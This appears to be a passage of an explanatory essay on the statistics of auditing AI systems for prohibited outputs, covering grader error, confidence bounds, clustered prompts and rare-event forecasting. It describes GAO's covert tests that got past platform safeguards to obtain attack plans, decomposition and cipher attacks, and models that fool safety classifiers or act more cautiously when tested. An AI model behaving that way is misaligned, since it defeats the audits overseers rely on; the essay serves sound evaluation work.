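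With a weak grader, the raw and corrected figures can be far apart. If MLCommons' ensemble flagged 40 percent of a system's answers, the corrected violation rate would be only 4.6 percent. MLCommons warns against treating its absolute rates as precise and instead grades each system against a fixed reference, using the same ensemble for both. By the same formula, if the ensemble has the same error rates on two systems, the gap between their flagged shares is 46 percent of the true gap, so the system with more violations still gets more flags.

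But error rates often vary. In *Escaping Alignment* (2026), the same answers gave attack success rates of 4.4, 0.3 or 0.12 percent depending on how they were graded, and nearly all of the main grader's flags on the 20 hardest prompts were false. Gao recommends reporting precision and recall (sensitivity) on a human-labeled sample and correcting the success rate for precision. The sample needs to come from the audit itself, because precision measured on a different mix of answers would give the wrong correction.

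If people can review every flag, they remove most false alarms, and the auditor only needs to correct for misses. With 40 confirmed violations and a sensitivity of 80 percent, the auditor estimates 40 / 0.8, or 50 in total. If the audit finds no violations, the auditor instead divides the upper confidence bound, the highest violation rate still compatible with the result, by the sensitivity. A sensitivity of 80 percent raises that bound by a factor of only 1.25, but with the least sensitive chat model in Gao's comparison, the factor would be almost 17.

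The factor of 1.25 assumes that the grader catches about 80 percent of the violations this particular system would produce. But a grader could average 80 percent by catching every recipe in plain English and none in cipher. Such a grader gives no upper bound for recipes in cipher, however many ciphered answers the auditor collects, because the correction would require dividing by zero.

Output filters make this problem worse because they remove the violations that classifiers recognize easily. The violations that reach the auditor tend to be ones that another classifier will also miss. An auditor who graded answers with the developer's own filter, at the same cutoff, would find nothing, since the filter would already have blocked every answer it could flag. An auditor testing a filtered system should therefore use a grader that works differently from the filter, and measure the grader's sensitivity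 on violations that got past a filter.

### Unclear cases

Suppose a system gives four of the five steps for making a poison. The missing step might be in any textbook, or it might be the one most people fail at. FORTRESS uses a separate rubric for each query, but an auditor with millions of queries can't write that many and needs more general rules. One option is to have experts draw up a confidential list of the steps that matter and to count any answer that supplies one of them as a violation.

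The auditor should set the scoring rule before seeing the answers. Kaur points out that the rule defines what counts as a violation, so a stricter grader that flags borderline answers will find a higher violation rate in the same model. Someone who changes the rule afterwards can raise or lower that rate.

An answer can also sound dangerous and be wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study of language models as graders, cites earlier findings that graders respond more to malicious wording than to real harmful knowledge, and that models have fooled safety classifiers with deceptive answers that sounded harmful. A fake recipe may still break a policy that forbids any text presented as weapons instructions, but it adds little to the danger. An auditor can separately count the answers that break the policy and the answers that an expert thinks would work. The second count will usually be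 small because experts' time is expensive.

With sexual images, a grader often has to judge age. A person in a generated picture has no true age to check an estimate against. The closest substitute is the judgment of several trained reviewers, who may disagree about a figure who could be 16 or 20. An auditor can choose a cautious cutoff, for example by sending every sexual image of someone who appears to be under 25 to human review. This catches more images of apparent minors, but reviewers also have to look at many images of apparent adults.

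### Harmful information in harmless pieces

Grading answers one at a time misses forbidden information that someone collects in pieces. *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov et al., 2024) studied attackers who split a forbidden question into smaller ones that a model will answer. This method extracted dangerous knowledge from a censored model more effectively than conventional jailbreaks did. The paper measures an attack by how much the model's answers together reveal about the forbidden answer, whether or not any single answer is prohibited.

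Suppose a forbidden question has eight equally plausible answers, and three replies each rule out half of them in a different way. Together, the replies leave only the correct answer, but any one of them alone leaves four possibilities, so a grader would have little reason to flag it.

Grading whole conversations helps if the attacker asks for all the pieces in one place, but fails if the attacker spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models. Blocking every piece would also block students and engineers, who ask many of the same questions. Glukhov and colleagues prove that any defense that limits this kind of leakage must make the model somewhat less useful. A test of five million unrelated messages can therefore support a claim that the system rarely gives prohibited answers, but not a claim that people can't get prohibited information from it.

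### What one confirmed violation proves

Suppose a grader flags a complete recipe, reviewers confirm that it is prohibited, and the auditor has saved the exact query, the settings and the full answer. The claim that the system cannot produce such content is then false, and this is the only conclusion about an entire system that a query test can settle outright. Kaur notes that a reproduced harmful output shows that the model can produce it, while a clean result provides almost no evidence either way, however many queries it covers.

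Reproducing the output rules out some errors, such as a corrupted log, but failing to reproduce it doesn't show that the first answer never happened. If the query has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting the recipe, ten more tries will probably all produce refusals. The auditor would need about 3,000 tries for a 95 percent chance of seeing the recipe again. If the developer cooperates, the auditor can instead look for the original exchange in the company's records.

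A reported violation is stronger evidence when the procedure rarely reports false ones. Kaur puts its strength at 1/ε, where ε is the chance that the procedure would report a violation from a system that cannot produce one. If ε is 1 in 1,000, the report makes the odds that the system can produce a violation 1,000 times higher.

In a large audit, ε has to account for every flag that people review. If a grader raises 5,000 false alarms and a reviewer wrongly confirms 1 in 1,000 of them, the audit will report about five violations from a system that produced none. A second reviewer with the same error rate would cut the expected number to 0.005 if their mistakes were independent. But if both misread the policy in the same way, they will confirm the same harmless answers, and reproducing those answers won't reveal the mistake.

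A single violation is weak evidence of how often violations occur. Kaur considers a test of 520 prompts with one harmful output. If the true rate is either 1 percent or 0.5 percent, this result favors the lower rate by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1 percent would be expected to produce about five harmful outputs. A test can refute the claim that a system never fails and also provide evidence that it fails less often than people feared. Repeating the successful query many times measures the rate for that query alone. If the recipe appears in 12 of 1,000 new tries, the query's elicitation probability is about 1.2 percent, but the auditor still doesn't know how many other queries would work.

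A confirmed violation also doesn't show that the recipe would work, or that it gives an attacker anything a search engine doesn't. Experts can judge whether the recipe would work. To learn what the AI system adds, a researcher could give one group the system and another group only a search engine, then compare what each achieves. Neither question matters for some content, such as sexual images of children, which are prohibited whether or not similar images exist elsewhere.

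### The GAO's covert tests

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, did more than confirm that an output broke a policy. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2026, GAO-27-108814), which became public on November 18, responded to Senator Maggie Hassan's request to examine how people could misuse commercially available AI. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios, an attack with a homemade bomb and an attack on the electrical grid. It used usage statistics to pick the four most popular platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned each to one scenario.

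In spring 2026, GAO investigators tested four AI platforms without the developers' knowledge. They ran one test on each platform, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). All four produced information that GAO judged feasible for planning and carrying out an attack, each in less than 12 hours. Safeguards responded in every test by refusing requests, removing information or suspending the account, but the investigators got around them with common techniques. GAO says the time needed could vary with the topic and the user's experience.

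Experts helped GAO decide which parts of the plans it could safely check, and the agency then verified the information through research, surveillance and interviews. One expert was a bomb squad commander, ABC News reports. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) notes that the plans also contained errors, such as misplaced roads. Radar Digital's *GAO* (2026) adds that the agency neither carried out the attacks nor validated every step. The finding that the plans were feasible therefore rests on expert judgment and partial checks, which are still much stronger evidence than a grader's verdict that an answer looks dangerous.

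The evidence that the platforms added to the danger is weaker. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours instead of weeks or months. Saving that much time could matter a great deal to an attacker. But in summarizing its method, GAO mentions no comparison group doing the same task with a search engine, so it's uncertain how much time the platforms saved.

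Four successful tests are enough to refute any claim that these systems could not help plan such attacks at the time. They also count against a claim that an attacker with 12 hours and common techniques would probably fail. If every such campaign had the same chance of success, below 47 percent, all four would succeed less than 5 percent of the time. The tests don't show which platform is safest, because each got only one test and they didn't all face the same scenario. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected to the comparison between models.

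FedScoop also reports a disagreement about how to count the answers. One company discussed more than 300 of GAO's prompts with the agency and said that a third had received benign answers, a third refusals and a third redirections toward something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, the GAO official who presented the tests, replied that "we got the nefarious information that we were after". Taken literally, the company's figures leave no harmful answers, but the thirds are presumably rounded and could omit a few. Or the investigators may have built part of the plan from answers that looked benign individually.

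All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests, and Google noted that GAO had used earlier models. Mascaro reports that Anthropic, in its letter, did not dispute that a determined tester can obtain harmful content by misrepresenting a request's purpose, but said it could not verify GAO's findings. GAO shared its findings with the companies when they asked. To prevent misuse, it did not publish the prompts or say which platforms produced each plan, so other researchers can't repeat the tests.

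## What millions of queries without a violation prove

GAO's four tests were easy to interpret because they all succeeded, but an audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. Suppose an auditor sends a system five million queries about nerve agents, people review every answer that the grader flags, and none turns out to be a violation. The violation rate might be zero, or it might be low enough that five million queries happened not to produce a violation.

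### The rule of three

If *p* is the violation rate on the auditor's query distribution, the chance that *n* independent queries produce no violations is (1 − *p*)^*n*. At a rate of 1 in 1 million, five million queries would produce no violations less than 1 percent of the time. At 1 in 10 million, they would produce none 61 percent of the time. Five million queries without a violation are therefore strong evidence against a rate of 1 in 1 million, but only weak evidence against 1 in 10 million.

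To get an upper confidence bound, the auditor looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out a complication rate above about 3 percent, but not a rate of 1 percent. For 99 percent confidence, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.6.

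The table applies the exact formula to three clean tests. The smallest is the size of AdvBench.

| Clean queries | Upper confidence bound (95%) | Equivalent to | Violations this allows in a billion similar queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 520 | 0.57% | 1 in 174 | 5.7 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1 in 33,000 | 30,000 |
| 5 million | 0.00006% | 1 in 1.7 million | 600 |

With an imperfect grader, the auditor has to divide these bounds by its sensitivity.

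The rule of three is a special case of a method that C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934, which also handles tests with violations. If a test finds *x* violations, the upper bound is the rate at which a test of that size would find *x* or fewer only 5 percent of the time:

Σ (from *k* = 0 to *x*) C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*) = 0.05

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* queries out of *n*. When *x* is zero, only the term (1 − *p*)^*n* remains. One violation in five million queries refutes the claim that violations are impossible, but it less than doubles the bound on their rate, from 6 in 10 million to 9.5 in 10 million.

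An auditor can also use the method to compute a lower bound alongside the upper bound. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, do this by splitting the permitted error between the two bounds. After a clean test, the lower bound is always zero, and the upper bound at 95 percent confidence becomes about 3.7/*n*. Auditors need to specify in their reports which version they used.

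An upper bound is not an estimate of the violation rate. If one auditor sends a system five million queries and another sends it 50,000, and neither finds a violation, the second auditor's bound will be 100 times as high. A regulator who ranked systems by their bounds would reward developers for paying for longer tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) warns that people who use such bounds in further calculations out of caution may get the opposite of what they intended.

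### Random draws from a named source

The calculation assumes that each query is a random draw from a source with fixed probabilities. A hand-picked list doesn't meet this condition. If experts write 500 prompts and a system answers all of them safely, the auditor has learned only how the system handles those 500 prompts. The bound of 3/500 would apply to a larger population only if the prompts were a random sample of it. Kaur computes a bound of 0.57 percent for a clean run of AdvBench, but it is unclear what population that percentage describes.

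An auditor can avoid this by defining the source of the queries first. For example, a program might choose a topic, a disguise and a language with stated probabilities, then write a query to match. The auditor freezes the program and decides how many queries to draw before starting the test. *BEAVER* (2025), which describes a tool for computing bounds on language models, follows this approach by drawing independent random prompts from a named distribution and limiting its claims to that distribution. It found with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of a set of adversarial contexts about privacy were risky for each of five models.

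Chance also affects which answer the system gives. If the auditor draws a new query each time and samples one answer to it, *p* is the average elicitation probability over the source, and the bound accounts for chance in both the query and the answer. But one clean answer doesn't show that the query can't elicit a violation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that sampling 10,000 answers per query increased the number of queries with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60.

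Developers have sometimes mixed up counts of queries and counts of answers. According to Kaur, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of them were harmful, so readers can't calculate the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience.

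### When five million queries count as 10,000

The queries must also be independent, but variants of one template tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this tendency with the intra-cluster correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the variants of a template succeed or fail independently and 1 if they all do the same. The design effect is the factor by which the correlation shrinks the useful size of the sample:

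design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of variants per template. Suppose an auditor uses 1,000 templates with 5,000 variants of each. With *m* = 5,000 and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is about 501. The five million queries then carry about as much information as 10,000 independent ones, and the bound rises from 6 in 10 million to about 3 in 10,000.

A simple case shows why the loss is so large. Suppose most templates never work, and each weak template works in a tenth of its variants, which makes ρ about 0.1. With 5,000 variants per template, the test is almost certain to expose any weak template it includes. A clean result means that 1,000 randomly chosen templates included no weak one, so by the rule of three, fewer than 3 in 1,000 templates from that source are weak. Since only a tenth of a weak template's variants work, the violation rate is below 3 in 10,000. Writing a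 million variants of each template instead of 5,000 would hardly change this bound, but doubling the number of templates would halve it.

The design effect gives only a first-order approximation. Kaur warns against putting the reduced sample size into the Clopper–Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials, and recommends a model that represents the correlation directly. One option is the beta-binomial model, in which the violation rate varies smoothly from template to template. For the same audit and the same correlation, this model gives a bound of about 5 in 100,000, which is one-sixth of the bound from the design effect but still almost 90 times the bound for independent queries.

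A clean test can't show which figure is closer to the truth, because without violations the auditor can't see how they cluster. The auditor has to take ρ from somewhere else, perhaps from a test of a less protected system, though even that may not be enough. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites research on medical trials showing that pilot studies are usually too small to estimate this correlation well.

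A correlation of 0.1 may be too low. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which individuals language models name in their answers, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers counted as only 407 independent answers. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, built many questions from each rule in a set. Questions from the same rule had correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, which reduced the benchmark's effective size to about 130 questions. Neither study tested safety, but both used the kind of repetition that auditors rely on to reach millions of queries. With a correlation of 0.9, the five million queries in the example would count as about 1,100, and the bound would be 0.27 percent.

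*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found dependence between prompts in widely used benchmarks. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of computing intervals for clustered questions, including Clopper–Pearson. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters produced intervals that contained the true value as often as they should. Developers rarely publish enough for readers to account for clustering themselves. In nine documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result with both an exact count of harmful outputs and an exact total, and found no information about how the results clustered.

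### Why the bound does not carry over to other queries

Even a random, independent sample can bound the violation rate only for the distribution it came from. Call the auditor's query distribution *Q* and another one *P*, perhaps the queries that real attackers send. Suppose the system fails on every query in some group *A* and on no others. If *A* almost never comes up in *Q* but makes up nearly all of *P*, the audit will almost certainly be clean even though nearly every query from *P* will yield a violation. A clean result on *Q* therefore places no upper limit on the violation rate for *P*, as Kaur points out. For example, an audit in English could be clean even if the system gives the recipe to anyone who asks in Swahili.

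To bound the violation rate for *P*, the auditor has to assume something about how *P* relates to *Q*. If no query is more than 100 times as likely under *P* as under *Q*, the violation rate for *P* is at most 100 times the rate for *Q*, so the bound of 6 in 10 million becomes 6 in 100,000. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary users if the auditor sampled from a large record of their conversations, but it isn't for attackers, who choose queries because they work, however rare those queries are in the test.

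### How far a clean result should change someone's mind

A bound is available after any clean test, however small, so its existence doesn't show that the test was worth much. Kaur measures the worth of a test by how far it should shift belief between two possibilities: that the system has an elevated violation rate *p*, or that it has an acceptable rate *rp*. In Kaur's examples *r* is 0.5, so the acceptable rate is half the elevated one. The chance of a clean result under the first possibility, divided by its chance under the second, is the likelihood ratio:

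Λ = [(1 − *p*) / (1 − *rp*)]^*n*

The new odds of an elevated rate are the earlier odds multiplied by Λ. For 520 queries without a violation, an elevated rate of 1 in 1,000 and an acceptable rate of 1 in 2,000, Λ is 0.77. Someone who initially thought the elevated rate was 50 percent likely should now think it is about 44 percent likely. For the same number of queries, Λ is closer to 1 when the suspected violations are rarer, so a clean result changes the odds less.

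The table shows how many clean, independent queries an auditor needs to support different conclusions. The first four columns of figures are Kaur's, and the last extends them with the same formulas.

| Conclusion | *p* = 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of an elevated rate fall by a factor of 2 | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 | 1.4 million |
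| A system with rate *p* would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 | 3.0 million |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 | 4.6 million |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 | 9.2 million |

AdvBench's 520 prompts are enough for a tenfold shift if the suspected rate is 1 percent, but too few for even a twofold shift if the rate is 0.1 percent. Kaur concludes that benchmarks of modest size are adequate for common kinds of harm but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. Comparing two systems takes more queries than testing one. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between violation rates of 0.5 percent and 1 percent, an auditor needs about 3,700 prompts for each system.

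How large a shift an auditor should require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose a regulator starts with even odds and thinks that releasing an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying a safe one. Kaur's rule then requires a hundredfold shift.

Once someone has set the required shift and the largest affordable number of independent queries, *N*, there is a rate below which even a clean test of that size falls short:

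*p*min ≈ −ln τ / (*N*(1 − *r*))

where τ is the likelihood ratio required, such as 0.5 for a twofold shift or 0.01 for a hundredfold one. Kaur sets *N* at 100,000 and gets a limit of 1.4 in 100,000 for a twofold shift. For violations rarer than that, Kaur argues, the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other evidence.

This limit comes from the budget, although Kaur presents it as an impossibility theorem. With five million independent queries, the limit for a twofold shift drops to about 2.8 in 10 million, and at the prices assumed earlier, five million single-message queries cost only $25,000. Independent queries are harder to get. If five million queries from 1,000 templates count as 10,000 independent ones, the limit rises to 1.4 in 10,000, which is worse than Kaur's. An auditor can sometimes avoid the limit by counting something more common than a full violation,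 such as a partial recipe, but the result then applies to partial recipes.

Kaur also compares a clean test with a test that finds exactly one violation. With 520 queries, the two results are equally strong evidence when the choice is between a violation rate of about 1.3 in 1,000 and half that rate. At higher rates, the clean result is stronger evidence. If the choice is between 2 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000, a clean test shifts the odds toward the lower rate by a factor of 1.7, while a single violation shifts them toward the higher rate by a factor of 1.2. At lower rates, the single violation is stronger evidence. If the choice is between 1 in 10,000 and half that, the factors are 1.03 for a clean test and 1.95 for a single violation.

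Kaur's main example, with a suspected rate of 1 percent, is easy to misread because both results favor the lower rate. The clean test favors it by about 14 to 1 and the single violation by the 7 to 1 mentioned earlier. The clean test therefore provides more evidence, 1.4 times as much on a logarithmic scale. With five million queries, the two results provide equal evidence when the suspected rate is about 1.4 in 10 million. If an auditor suspects a rate of 1 in 100 million, a single confirmed recipe is far more informative than a clean test.

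Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, part of a security company. Kaur acknowledges that the mathematics is elementary, and anyone can check it with a calculator. Comparing two specific rates is more debatable, since a real system could have any rate, but changing *r* from 0.5 to almost zero only halves the number of queries needed.

### Failed campaigns and positive controls

Kaur applies the same reasoning to adaptive campaigns by replacing the two violation rates with *q*₁, the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe system, and *q*₀, the chance that it succeeds against an acceptably safe one. One failed campaign then multiplies the odds that the system is unsafe by (1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

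Kaur illustrates this with hypothetical figures that were not measured in any real campaign. Suppose a campaign breaks 90 percent of unsafe systems and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. It then fails against 10 percent of unsafe systems and 90 percent of safe ones, so a failure shifts the odds toward safety by a factor of 9. A fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts without a violation to match this if the elevated rate were 1 in 1,000. But if the campaign also breaks 85 percent of safe systems, perhaps because its grader counts textbook chemistry as a recipe, a failure shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5. If it breaks 90 percent of both, a failure is not evidence either way.

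Even when an attack method has a high success rate, a clean result is meaningful only if the auditor also knows how often the method appears to succeed against systems that are safe enough.

Because Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, the rule of three applies to campaigns instead of queries. If an auditor runs 5,000 independent campaigns of 1,000 queries each and all fail, the upper bound on a campaign's chance of success is 3 in 5,000, or 0.06 percent. If the auditor instead uses all five million queries in one continuous search that also fails, there is only one trial, and the exact formula gives a nearly worthless bound of 95 percent. Counting that search as five million trials would wrongly give a bound of 6 in 10 million. Kaur considers this error the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favor.

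To measure *q*₁, an auditor needs a positive control, a reference system known to be able to produce the prohibited content. The auditor runs the same campaign against it and records how often the campaign succeeds. Kaur notes that laboratories routinely build such references but almost never report the success rate, and argues that the strength of a clean result as evidence can't be judged without it. Even ten successes in ten campaigns would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that *q*₁ is above 74 percent.

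The choice of control matters too. Almost any campaign will get a recipe from a model with no refusal training, but that doesn't show that the campaign would find one narrow weakness in a well-defended system. A better control might be a copy of the audited system in which someone has planted a weakness without telling the testers. If the audited system recognizes tests and behaves more cautiously during them, *q*₁ measured on the control will be too high for that system. Estimating *q*₀ is harder still, since it requires a system that everyone agrees is acceptably safe. An auditor who has only an upper bound on *q*₀ can use that bound and get a cautious answer.

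### The same limit in aircraft and reactor software

Engineers faced this problem around 1990, when some safety-critical equipment in civil aircraft had to have a failure probability below one in a billion per hour. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, started from the same expression, (1 − *p*)^*n*, and calculated how long testers would have to wait for a failure. If software has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, a single test computer would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 computers, the average wait would still be 114 years.

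Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other evidence, such as good engineering practice and backup software. They concluded that combining this evidence with tests supported stronger claims, but that those claims were often still several orders of magnitude too weak.

A popular AI service could need comparably low rates. Suppose it answers a billion queries a day and its developer wants at most one violation a year. The violation rate could be no higher than 1 in 365 billion, and showing this with 95 percent confidence would take about 1.1 trillion queries without a violation. At half a cent each, they would cost about $5.5 billion.

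Butler and Finelli also examined testing several layers of protection separately and multiplying their failure rates, which is valid only if the layers fail independently. If three versions of a program each fail independently once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two of them do, the system would fail about three times in a trillion runs. But in an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI model and its output filter could also fail together. A request in cipher that gets past the model's refusal training may produce an answer in cipher, which the filter can't read.

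In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They noted that cheaper computing had made very large tests feasible. But as tests grow, doubts about the test equipment and the "oracle", the method for deciding whether each output is correct, come to matter more than sample size. In an AI audit, the oracle is the grader, which is often far less reliable than a check on whether a reactor shut down.

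Tests have worked well for modest claims. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes a nuclear reactor's protection system that had to fail less than once in 1,000 demands to shut the reactor down. That level of reliability was enough because the plant had other defenses. The parties agreed that a simulator could produce realistic demands and that they could correctly judge every response. Under those conditions, 4,603 demands without a failure establish the claim with 99 percent confidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recommends statistical testing but recognizes that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. An AI auditor could likewise make a modest claim about one safeguard among several, but would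 still lack an agreed way to simulate attackers.

### What a patch does to the count

A developer who learns of a violation during an audit usually patches the weakness and asks the auditor to continue. The auditor then has to decide how many of the earlier queries that produced no violation still count as evidence about the patched model.

In the reactor case, the regulator proposed treating the repaired software as new and repeating the original test. Littlewood and Wright show that this isn't always cautious. If the auditor counts the failure and gives no credit for the repair, the claim requires 6,636 demands in total instead of 4,603. After a failure on the 1,000th demand, the software must therefore handle about 5,635 more demands without failing, over 1,000 more than in the original test. After a failure near the end of the original test, it must handle only about 2,030 more, so repeating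 the full test would be stricter than necessary.

If an audit planned for five million clean queries finds one violation, the auditor needs about 7.9 million queries in total to support the same upper bound on the violation rate at 95 percent confidence. That means about 6.9 million more clean queries if the violation occurs at query one million, or 3.9 million more if it occurs at query four million.

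A cautious auditor would give no credit for the patch, because nobody knows how much of the violation rate the patched weakness accounted for. Littlewood and Wright cite evidence that software faults differ by several orders of magnitude in how much they contribute to failures. A patch can also create new weaknesses, which their calculation doesn't allow for. The auditor would therefore require at least five million new queries after any patch, and more if the violation came early. The queries have to be newly drawn because a developer who has seen the old ones can train the model to refuse them.

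Even when a series of patches lowers a program's failure rate, reaching a strict safety requirement can take an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure rate fell from 98 percent to 0.08 percent of inputs over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

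A developer can also repeat the audit until it finds no violations. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system tested often enough will eventually pass, even if nobody repairs it. If a system's violation rate is 6 in 10 million, each audit of five million queries has a 5 percent chance of finding nothing. After 14 audits, the developer has a better than even chance of having at least one clean report, so readers of that report need to know about the other 13 audits.

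## Estimating violations too rare to appear in the test

A count of violations doesn't show how close the other queries came to producing one. Suppose two systems each refuse all 1,000 of an auditor's requests for a prohibited recipe. The most effective request has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting the recipe from the first system each time it is sent, and a 1 in 10 billion chance from the second. The audits give the same result, but anyone who repeats that request a few thousand times on the first system will probably get the recipe. An auditor who could measure such small probabilities would know how close each system is to failing and could estimate what a much larger test would find.

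These near misses are common. The 10,000-sample experiment mentioned earlier, from *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 74 percent of them at least once in 10,000 tries. With few tries per request, it gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but after 1,000 tries it had given them to more requests.

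### Forecasting the worst query

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues use elicitation probabilities from a small test to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set of queries. Their method has five steps.

1. Draw test queries at random from one source and measure the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
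3. Take the ten queries with the highest scores. For each, note the share of all test queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, that share is 1 in 1,000 for the top query and 1 in 100 for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = *a*ψ + *b*, to those ten points.
5. Follow the line to a share of 1/*n*. The score at that point is the forecast for the worst of *n* queries, and *p* = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns it back into a probability.

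For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries the tenth-highest elicitation probability is 10^−6, the highest is 10^−4, and the rest of the top ten lie on a line between them. Sampling one answer per query would almost certainly reveal no violation. If the line continues, the highest probability would rise to about 10^−2.7 in a test of 10,000 queries, because each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks its exponent by a third.

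| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (measured) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three patterns, and one of them, the Gumbel distribution, produces a line like this. Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel pattern partly because a language model's errors shrink along a similar curve as developers train it longer, and trying more queries resembles more training. This analogy makes the line worth trying, but its predictions still have to be tested before anyone relies on them.

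For the main test, the researchers chose 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological topics. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries about each. The researchers then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both.

When the researchers forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes and forecast sizes, 72 percent of the forecasts for the worst query came that close. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 percent figure, the other 28 percent were off by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of more than 3,000. An auditor who makes a single forecast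 can't tell whether it is one of these.

Forecasts that are too low do the most harm, because they make a system look safer than it is. The method that fits a line to the top ten scores forecast too low in 34 percent of cases. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, did so in 72 percent of cases and was off by a factor of about 250 on average. Increasing the test from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the line method's typical error by a factor of almost five.

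The same line can help to forecast the chance of at least one violation when a system answers *n* queries once each:

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

The chance of at least one violation can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of a million queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a violation, the system will almost certainly produce at least one, and about ten on average. Jones and colleagues saw this effect in their data, and their forecasts of the overall chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

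### What the forecasts leave out

For most of these results, the researchers measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing a key fact, not the probability of harmful answers in general. They chose this measure because they could compute it from the model's output probabilities without sampling any answers, but it misses answers that state the same fact in other words. In a smaller check, they sampled 100 or 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telling keyword. The forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of only about 1.5. But large errors were less possible in this check, because a query needed an elicitation probability of roughly 1 in 500 to register at all.

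An auditor with only black-box access usually can't see output probabilities and has to sample too. Five million queries would allow 5,000 answers to each of 1,000 different queries, which gives a 95 percent chance of seeing a violation from any given query that produces one at least 1 time in 1,700. But the method needs ten queries that have each produced a violation. If the audit is completely clean, every measured probability is zero and the auditor can't fit a line. The forecast is therefore most useful to auditors who can see output probabilities or have already found a few violations.

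Jones and colleagues also assume that future queries come from the same source as the test queries, and that attackers don't adapt to the model's answers. Even when the source is the same, the line can give a wrong forecast. For example, the auditor's software hits the cipher weakness described earlier once in ten million queries, so the top ten of 1,000 test queries would all be in plain English. A line through them would predict a gradual rise and wouldn't show that one query in ten million works every time.

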